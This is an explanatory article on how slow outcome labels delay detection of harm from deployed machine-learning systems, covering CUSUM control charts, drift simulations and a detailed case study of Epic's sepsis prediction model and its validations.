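# Slow feedback on deployed AI systems: how harm goes undetected and how monitoring can find it sooner

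## How late feedback hides harm

Deployed AI systems commonly get slow feedback. The evidence that shows whether a decision was right arrives weeks, months or years later. Until then, operators can only partly tell how well the system is working, and a fault introduced last month can keep causing harm while every routine check looks normal.

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to score each card payment and either allow or block it, and thieves discover a kind of purchase that the model scores as safe. These payments go through like any others until cardholders read their statements and complain. The bank gets an *outcome label*, a record of whether a decision was right, only after they complain. The time between the decision and its label is the *label delay*. The *feedback loop* is the whole path from the system's decision to its outcome and back to someone who can change the system.

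In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the wait for the label the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, months to years in insurance claims, and sometimes years in clinical prediction. Payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model.

### Five parts of detection delay

The people on the receiving end care less about label delay than about *detection delay*, the time between the start of a harm and the moment someone responsible recognises it. It has five parts, each with its own causes: the harm appears, someone records it, enough cases accumulate, someone traces them to the system, and someone acts. (Strictly, action comes after recognition. But the damage runs on until somebody stops it, so it belongs in the count.)

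At the bank, the harm appears almost at once, when the money leaves the account, whereas a tumour that a scan-reading system misses may take years to become apparent. The bank fraud is recorded only if the cardholder reads the statement and complains, and staff file the complaint where the model's owners will see it. Cases then have to accumulate before the owners can tell that the model has a problem, because every fraud model misses some fraud.

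Operators find tracing an alarm to its cause the hardest part to plan for. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, describes an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and an alarm goes off. A marketing campaign may have brought in older shoppers for a few days, in which case nothing is wrong. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger shoppers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have altered a data format, so that the model is now working from corrupted inputs. The alarm looks the same in all three cases, and an engineer has to check error logs, campaign dates and market news to tell them apart. Poorly set thresholds make this worse, because staff who have chased many false alarms become slower to investigate the next one.

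Action can be slow even when nobody doubts the problem. Regulated banks, for example, put model changes through quality checks and manual validation. Solozobov estimates that these checks and the label delay together can mean a suspected problem takes six months or longer to confirm. Halving the label delay helps a bank little if its validation team has a three-month queue.

### Labels that are late, missing or wrong

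Waiting longer helps when labels are late, but some labels never arrive. A cardholder who overlooks a small fraudulent charge will not report it, so the bank keeps counting that payment as genuine. A payment that the model blocked has no outcome to record. This is the problem of selective labels, and it is far more serious in lending. Other labels arrive but are wrong, and collecting more of them makes the resulting figure more precise without correcting it. For example, a cardholder may forget a purchase and dispute it, or a hospital patient may recover because a warning led doctors to treat them, which makes the warning look like a false alarm in the record.

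At first, late labels can't be told apart from missing ones. Frauds that nobody has reported yet are recorded as good payments, so the latest weeks always look better than they will turn out to be. Operators usually guard against this by scoring only weeks old enough for nearly all complaints to have come in, which is the reason for the 120-day wait. As a result, they always see the system as it was four months ago.

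### The CUSUM chart

When the labels arrive, someone has to decide whether a bad week was due to chance or a real change. The simplest control chart compares each week separately with a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations from the baseline. This works for a sudden large jump but is poor at detecting a small, lasting rise, because no single week stands out and the chart doesn't use data from earlier weeks.

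In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a chart that adds up small departures, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. For a rise in errors it is:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − baseline − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

Here x_t is the number of errors in week t, the baseline is the number in a normal week, k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and h is the alarm limit. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, that subtracting k each week keeps the sum near zero in normal times. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it would fall below zero prevents a long run of good weeks from offsetting later bad ones. The sum passes h only when there is a lasting excess of errors above the baseline plus k.

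The standard advice is to set k at half the rise you want to detect. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, with this choice, no other chart with the same rate of false alarms detects a rise of that size sooner on average. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, when the average shifts by half a standard deviation, a three-standard-deviation chart takes an average of 155 observations to detect the shift, and a CUSUM chart takes 38. For a shift of one standard deviation, the figures are 44 and 10. The three-standard-deviation chart is faster for a shift of three standard deviations, at 2.0 observations against 2.6, so many operators run both.

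A low h brings quick alarms and many false ones. Bourazas gives an approximation, due to David Siegmund, for the average number of observations before a false alarm, with k and h in standard deviations:

[e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1] / 2k²

Replacing k by k minus the size of the shift turns the same expression into the average wait for a true alarm. Take a system that makes 1,000 decisions a week and normally gets 100 of them wrong. Chance alone moves that count by a standard deviation of about 9.5. Suppose that the errors rise by just that much, to about 110 a week, and that k is half the rise, about 5 errors. The formula and the table of limits in the lectures then give these averages:

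| Alarm limit h | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks of labelled data to catch the rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 errors | 50 | 5 |
| 33 errors | 200 | 7 |
| 42 errors | 500 | 9 |
| 48 errors | 1,000 | 10 |

Raising the chart's limit, h, enough to cut false alarms twentyfold only about doubles the wait for a true alarm. This is because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, while the wait for a true alarm grows linearly. A team with too many false alarms should therefore usually raise the limit before considering switching the chart off.

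These figures assume that the weeks are independent, but real error counts often come in runs. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring observations, a chart set for one false alarm in 200 observations produces one in 38, according to Bourazas. The remedy Bourazas gives is to model the runs first and chart what the model doesn't explain. Two refinements matter for software that changes often. First, after a repair, an operator can start the sum at half of h instead of zero. In the textbook chapter's example, this cuts the average wait to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35, and shortens the gap between false alarms only from 465 to 430. Second, when an alarm comes, the last week in which the sum was zero is an estimate of when the trouble began, which narrows the search for the cause.

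Factories have long used CUSUM charts, and ISO's *Control charts* (2021) sets an international standard for them. Researchers have recently adapted them to machine learning. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) presents a version that compares a model's predicted probabilities with the outcomes that follow. It needs no access to the model's internals, so a customer could run it on a vendor's product. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the idea within a single text to find where a language model starts making things up. At the same false alarm rate, adding up the evidence across tokens (word fragments) detected the start 4.5 tokens sooner than testing the same score one token at a time (95% interval 1.8 to 7.1).

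### A common error and a rare one

If errors in the same system jump from 100 to 150 a week, the half-the-rise rule gives k = 25. We set h = 40. Each week of 150 errors adds 150 − 100 − 25 = 25 to the sum. The sum is 25 after one labelled week and 50 after two, so it passes h and triggers the alarm in the second week of labelled data.

The operator needs two weeks of labels to detect the excess errors, however late the labels arrive. If the labels are instant, the alarm comes at the end of week 2, after the system has made 100 more errors than it should have. If they arrive four weeks late, the alarm comes at the end of week 6, after 300 excess errors. If they arrive 52 weeks late, it comes at the end of week 54, after 2,700.

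Better statistics would hardly help here, but faster labels could prevent most of the excess errors. The jump is more than five standard deviations, so even the simple three-standard-deviation chart would catch it in the first labelled week, preventing only 50 errors. Suppose instead that reviewers check 100 randomly chosen decisions a week and can recognise an error without waiting for the outcome. On average they would find an excess of three standard deviations after checking about 325 decisions, in the fourth week. By then the system would have made about 200 excess errors, compared with 2,700 for the operator who waits a year.

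A rare harm, by contrast, can take more than a year to detect even with instant labels. Suppose that one decision in 10,000 does serious damage, and that this rate doubles. At 1,000 decisions a week, the average rises from 0.1 cases a week to 0.2. After n weeks the expected excess is 0.1n cases, while the standard deviation of the count at the old rate is √(0.1n). The excess reaches three standard deviations when 0.1n = 3√(0.1n), which gives n = 90. By then the operator would expect 18 cases instead of nine. Some doubt would remain even with 18 cases, because at the old rate chance alone would produce 18 or more in about one in 190 such periods.

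A CUSUM chart is also slow to detect the doubling. In Bourazas's version for rare counts, each case adds 1 to the sum and each week subtracts 0.144. After the doubling, the sum rises by an average of only 0.056 a week, so it takes about 18 weeks to rise by 1.

| Label delay | Common error: weeks to alarm | Common error: excess errors | Rare harm: weeks to a three-standard-deviation excess | Rare harm: excess cases |
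| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| 4 weeks | 6 | 300 | 94 | 9 |
| 52 weeks | 54 | 2,700 | 142 | 14 |

A one-year delay in labels makes the wait to detect the common error 27 times as long, but it lengthens the wait for the rare harm by only a little over half. An operator who pays for faster labels still waits 90 weeks to detect the rare harm, and a weekly audit of 100 decisions would take 900 weeks to detect it.

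Detecting the rare harm sooner takes either more data or a more common event to count. As a rule of thumb, a three-standard-deviation excess takes about 9p/d² decisions to appear, where p is the old rate, assumed small, and d is the rise. Ten operators of the same size who pooled their records would reach the 90,000 decisions in nine weeks. Alternatively, a single operator can count near misses as a *proxy signal*, something measurable early that stands in for the later outcome. If one decision in 100 ends in a near miss and near misses double when the harm does, 900 decisions are enough, and the operator makes that many in less than a week. But if near misses stay level while serious cases double, the proxy misses the rise, and only the slow count of serious cases reveals it.

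### One detector, four label delays

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, tested how label delay affects a trained classifier. They trained the classifier on a survey of technology workers' mental health to predict which respondents had sought treatment. They then built a synthetic copy of the surveyed population in which they could alter one relationship at a time. Over 20 steps, they halved the strength of the link between saying that mental health interferes with work and saying that one has sought treatment. They meant this to represent workers who come to see professional help as out of reach and try to cope alone.

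This is a form of *drift*, a change after launch in a system's inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Here the inputs looked the same as before and only their relation to outcomes had changed, so monitoring the inputs alone gave no reliable alarm. Meanwhile, the classifier's *positive predictive value*, the share of its flags that are true cases, fell from 78% to 69%.

The label-based detector raised an alarm whenever this value was more than five percentage points below its starting level. Each step contained 500 cases, or about 1.7 days at an assumed 300 cases a day. The first alarm came at step 6 (around day 10) with instant labels and at step 10 (around day 17) with labels one week late. With labels a month or a year late, the detector raised no alarm.

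That last result depends heavily on where the simulation stops. Its twenty steps cover about five weeks, so an operator whose labels arrive a month late had barely begun to see the drifted cases when it ended. If the same first alarm is shifted later by the length of the delay, it comes at step 24 for a one-month delay and at step 225, more than a year after the drift began, for a one-year delay. The experiment therefore supports the worked example's arithmetic but adds little to it.

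The detector was unsteady even with instant labels. It fired at step 6, stopped for three steps, and fired continuously only from step 10. With 500 cases per step, chance alone moves the measured value by two or three points, so an alarm with a five-point threshold switches on and off. A team that waited for confirmation would have lost another week. A CUSUM chart accumulates evidence across steps instead of judging each step separately.

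Lafrance and colleagues recommend looking for the weakness before launch. In their synthetic population, the positive predictive value dropped below 70% once the link had weakened by about a third (95% interval 21% to 44%), and they found this without any labels from live use. The test is sensible, but it covers only the changes that somebody thought of in advance.

### What monitoring practice lacks

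The charts and formulas have been available for decades, so a lack of mathematics does not explain why harms go unnoticed. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what practitioners find missing. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers. The survey catalogues opinions and does not measure how many operators have each problem, but the complaints concern every part of the delay between a harm's appearance and its detection.

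Participants described problems with recording harm, including outcome data that is late, expensive or absent. Organisations have little incentive to report incidents, each incident database applies its own criteria, and what reaches the databases depends heavily on news coverage. Participants also said that harm that accumulates is expensive to detect, because it takes extra logging and longer observation. Harm is hard to trace because a company that builds on someone else's model often cannot see inside it, and the model's developer often cannot see how customers use it. Rao and colleagues also found no trusted guidelines for monitoring methods and tools, and no agreement on how often to monitor or who should do it. One workshop participant asked who could act on a problem if monitoring found one.

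*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools and procedures for overseeing machine learning in use. Most of these tools and procedures detect, document or govern one isolated part of a system's life. Few assign a live warning to a named person who must respond to it, and few of the studies followed long-term use in a working organisation.

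## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and about a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it. It usually appears quickly, so a system that predicts it should be easy to monitor. Half of the sepsis patients in one large Michigan cohort met the diagnostic criteria within five hours of admission, so a hospital can check most predictions within days. Yet American hospitals used their most common sepsis model for about three years before anyone independent of its maker published a test of it.

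Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a weighted formula that turns about 50 items in a patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders, into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital picks a threshold, and staff see an alert when a patient's score reaches it. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

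### The first independent test

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published the first independent validation of the model, covering 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis using criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores that came too late to serve as a warning. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the research. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. Even if staff answered only the first alert for each patient, they would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis, as Malcom notes in *Popular sepsis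 prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The Michigan researchers also measured how well the model ranks patients, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents, but the researchers found 0.63.

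Jercich reports Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic objected that Michigan's alert threshold of 6 was low and suited a rapid-response team that wants to examine many patients, and that hospitals have to tune the model before use. But 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's wards did receive alerts at that score. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

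Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Those patients made up 7% of the sepsis cases, a figure the researchers cited as evidence of how little the model contributed. Whether identifying them justifies alerts in nearly 7,000 hospital stays depends on how much staff time and attention the alerts take, and the published exchange includes no measurement of that.

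The need for enough cases explains little of the long wait for this result. With all 2,552 of Michigan's sepsis cases, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.62 to 0.64. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so 40 cases would have given one about eight times as wide, roughly 0.55 to 0.71. Even the top of that interval is below the bottom of Epic's range. Michigan saw about eight cases a day and so collected 40 every five days, though a hospital with two cases a week would need about five months. Most of the three years therefore went on other things. Someone had to decide to check the model, settle on a definition of sepsis and work out which scores had come before it. Publication then came 20 months after the last patient in the study went home.

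### No single label for sepsis

No single entry in a hospital record shows whether a patient had sepsis and when it began. Epic trained version 1 on billing codes and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that billing practice varies between hospitals. He also pointed out that a model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured the model against different outcomes, and Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

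The measured accuracy of a sepsis model depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, gave 5,832 cases, and the second version of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.89. The CDC's surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85, and a definition adapted from Medicare's quality measure gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94. A hospital's AUROC could therefore change by 0.09 without any change to the model, and a vendor and its customer can disagree about accuracy even when both report honest figures.

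### Antibiotic orders as inputs

Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the order raises the score of a patient they are treating. In a later check of the records, the higher score looks like a correct prediction, although it gave the doctors no new information. Researchers call this problem label leakage.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the same sepsis model three times on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, each time discarding more of the later predictions. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a system flags.

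| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs that clinicians suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before any of these orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

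Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole fall, because any model has less information to use early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell by 0.15 over the same step, so more than half of the loss may come from the shortage of early data. Either way, version 1 gave doctors little help when they needed it.

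### Version 2

In a statement carried in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic says that it began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results came out, and released it to customers in August 2022. Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. Epic switched to the Sepsis-3 definition, which it said had not existed when it developed version 1. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, company documents showed that Epic had also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use.

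Wong, Currey and colleagues published the first multicentre validation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, in February 2026, about three and a half years after the release. They studied 227,091 hospital encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis, at four health systems. Each health system had trained version 2 on its own records and used it for live alerts, while version 1 kept calculating scores in the background for the same patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold at the score that gave 60% sensitivity.

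| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case arising within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and on every measure. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. The redesign also seems to have removed most of the leakage. Version 2's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted just the predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. In Massachusetts, however, counting only predictions made before the first lactate order cut the AUROC from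 0.89 to 0.75.

The thresholds are the most useful result for a hospital. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan's setting but not at Emory's, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get too many alerts or miss most of its cases. The last row of the table also qualifies the 60%. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour. If these patients count as missed, the model flagged about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory, though it could not have warned of their sepsis more than an hour ahead.

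Two features of the study may make the model look better than it is. The study's definition of sepsis requires orders for cultures and antibiotics, so it excludes untreated cases. The alerts were also live, so an alert may have prompted the orders that later confirmed it. Sepsis rates stayed level after the launch, which suggests that this effect was small. Treatment can also prevent the predicted outcome, which makes a model look worse than it is, and addressing that problem requires separate methods.

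Hospitals have been slow to move to version 2, the better model. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Harris Health, a public system in Houston, launched version 1 in December 2022, when version 2 was already out. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied its two emergency departments the following year in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*. They found that 3,180 of 5,433 sepsis patients had no alert, and that half of the alerts for the rest came only after sepsis had begun.

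### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

A patient who stays for a week receives hundreds of scores, so researchers have to decide what counts as one prediction. Most studies use one score per patient, the highest before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The alternative is to check, for each score, whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours.

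*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model both per patient and per prediction, using 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one when measured per patient, but an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one when measured per prediction. The per-patient results look better partly because that method discards false alarms that went off long before sepsis began. Also, patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm, while those with sepsis stayed about a week.

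The gap is probably larger at Tufts than it would be at most hospitals, because Tufts tested the model without training it on local data. At the four systems in the February study, the AUROC per prediction was 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window. A nurse can still learn little from the per-patient figure about how often an alert will be right.

The usual remedy for too many alerts is to silence a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and it cut alerts substantially in their simulation. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, and the silence then blocks a later alert that would have been timely. A hospital that silences alerts should therefore test the model with the silence in place.

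### Local validation before and after launch

The Epic sepsis model's accuracy varies so much between hospitals that a national figure is a poor guide to any one of them. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled published results for version 1 of the model and got an AUROC of 0.65, but across nine hospitals in one network the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2025 and found only three studies of the sepsis model that met their criteria.

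Hospitals could have checked the sepsis model's accuracy themselves. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that customers could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy measurements. But nobody required hospitals to check, and many health systems installed such tools without testing them on their own patients. Hospitals could also skip the tuning that Epic called "required".

The standard way to test before launch is a silent run. The hospital lets the model score live patients but hides the scores from staff, so the alerts can't influence treatment. Mass General Brigham did this from March to August 2024. Its team first trained version 2 of the model on about 250,000 earlier visits. During the run, it stored a score for every adult patient every 15 minutes, and afterwards it identified the sepsis cases and compared them with the scores. A reviewer also checked 35 randomly chosen records by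 hand to confirm that the automated definitions worked. The team could then estimate, for each alert threshold, how many cases the model would catch and how many patients staff would have to evaluate. At a threshold of 9, for example, the model would catch 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, and staff would evaluate about nine patients for each case found.

After launch, the easiest check is to keep the old model running silently next to the new one, as the four health systems did. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether patients benefit, however. For evidence of benefit, Epic can cite a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care with the sepsis warning displayed. Patients in the second group got antibiotics almost an hour sooner, had shorter stays and lived longer, as Epic's Emily Barey told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses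 new research on its sepsis early warning model*. The trial is better evidence of benefit than any AUROC, but it took place at a single hospital that stopped it early, and trials that stop early tend to overstate effects. MetroHealth had also built a response around the warning, with pharmacists and doctors working together. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found version 1 did not improve the time to antibiotics. The difference may lie in what staff did with the alerts. Barey advised validating the model first and then trying it live.

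### What the nurses noticed

Michigan had received a much faster signal about version 1 from its nurses. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses were reporting more than they could handle. Singh told Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, that these reports were the main reason for studying the alerts.

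In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted sepsis alerts in four health systems, using an alert threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
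| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |

Between the first and last rows, alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. A three-standard-deviation chart, with the eight weeks before the first case as the baseline, would have set a limit of about 1,047 alerts a day. The daily total was just below that limit in the second week and passed it in the third, about when Michigan paused the alerts for its nurses. For the share of patients with an alert, the limit would have been 10.3%, and the chart would have raised an alarm in the first week. The total took longer to pass its limit because the number of patients was falling. A single hospital's figures would be noisier than these, but the share takes no extra work to calculate and needs no outcome labels.

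Alert volume measures the load on staff, not whether the alerts are wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have warranted an alert. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as other patients, which suggests that most of the surge in alerts came from the change in patients. Checks on the model's inputs can help to show whether extra alerts reflect sicker patients or errors.

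Alert volume also doesn't reveal the patients the model misses. In the two months before the pandemic, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%, so a control chart would not have flagged a problem. The Michigan validation covers the preceding year, when the same model at the same threshold missed two in three sepsis cases. The model had this weakness from the start, so a chart had no change to detect. Nurses could complain about false alarms because the alarms interrupted them, but missed cases produced no alert and came to light only when researchers compared the model's scores with patient records.

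## Medical warnings that change the outcome they predict

A sepsis warning that works can look like a mistake in the hospital's records. The system flags a patient who is heading for septic shock, a doctor starts antibiotics early, and the patient recovers. Anyone who later compares warnings with outcomes sees that no septic shock followed this warning and counts it as a false alarm.

Treatment can make it hard to check the predictions of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Bayesian Health (2026), which sells TREWS, announced in May that the system had become the first continuous AI sepsis monitor cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that TREWS estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care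 alone. Once a doctor adds treatment, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Doctors do respond to TREWS by ordering the first antibiotics more often and sooner. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so some of that difference may come from which patients they chose.

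Clinicians who open a TREWS alert can enter whether they think the patient has sepsis, and these entries largely avoid the problem because they are usually made before treatment has had much time to work. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that over two years at five hospitals, clinicians made entries for 89% of 31,591 alerts, usually within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those cases. The entries are a fast proxy signal that is easy to collect, but they cover only patients with an alert and reflect the opinion of someone who has just seen it.

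### An unchanged model that appears to get worse

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 900 would deteriorate. The model's positive predictive value is therefore 40%, and its sensitivity is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the 40 deteriorations. The records then contain 20 deteriorations among the flagged patients and 20 among the rest, so the observed positive predictive value is 20% and the observed sensitivity is 50%.

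A hospital with only these figures might conclude that the model had decayed. It would see the same 20% if the model really had decayed and the treatment did nothing:

| | Without extra treatment | Same model, treatment saves half | Decayed model, useless treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
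| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% | 33% |

Outcomes among patients without an alert separate the two explanations. If alerts are the only way the model affects care, these patients get the same treatment as before, so their outcomes are still a fair test of the model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, therefore needs no correction. A hospital can put the deterioration rate of unflagged patients on a control chart straight away. A rise from 2.2% to 4.4%, as in the last column, would be a reason to investigate, though a sicker group of patients could also cause it. The check is also less reliable if the absence of an alert reassures staff and they treat those patients less.

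The distortion can be very large. Ansari and colleagues took a published model that predicts deterioration on hospital wards and altered its patient records to simulate doctors treating more of the flagged patients, with more success. As the share of flagged patients treated and the treatment success rate both approached 100%, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's predictions had not changed. The model did worse than random scores because the simulated doctors saved the patients it ranked highest.

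*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that Epic's sepsis model scored poorly at Michigan because its alerts helped doctors prevent the sepsis it predicted. This probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall. The model flagged 843 of Michigan's 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33%. For its true sensitivity to be 60%, the alerts would have had to prevent about 1,700 more cases, or two for every flagged case that occurred. That seems unlikely, because the model rarely warned doctors before they suspected sepsis themselves.

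### Predictions that bring about the outcome

Prediction can also lead to less care, and a harmful model can then look better after launch than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited and still gives it to patients who don't.

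Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second survive six months. Under the new policy, only 20 of the first group survive, and still 60 of the second. Twenty more patients have died, and the model's AUROC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71. The prediction that patients with fast-growing tumours would die early has become more accurate because the centre stopped treating them.

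This suggests a way to read a change in AUROC, if the hospital knows whom it treated before and whom it treats now:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |
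| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |

Sepsis alerts come closest to the first row, where a falling AUROC is good news, and the radiotherapy example is in the third. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved the table's results for a very simple setting, in which the model splits patients into two groups, doctors previously treated everybody or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes at launch, so a rising AUROC must mean the gap between the groups has widened. Few hospitals meet these conditions, and the researchers advise using the table only to look back at models that hospitals launched without a proper test. In their numerical experiments, though, some harmful models had a stable or rising AUROC even though no treatment effects were extreme.

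Calibration is a better check here. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted survival of 40%, about 40% survive. In the radiotherapy example, the model would still predict 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours while only 20% survived, so a calibration check would reveal the gap. But a successful model also loses its calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after launch only if doctors' treatment decisions stay the same or change only where the treatment has no effect. A hospital that insists on stable calibration across all its patients will therefore accept only models that don't change those patients' outcomes.

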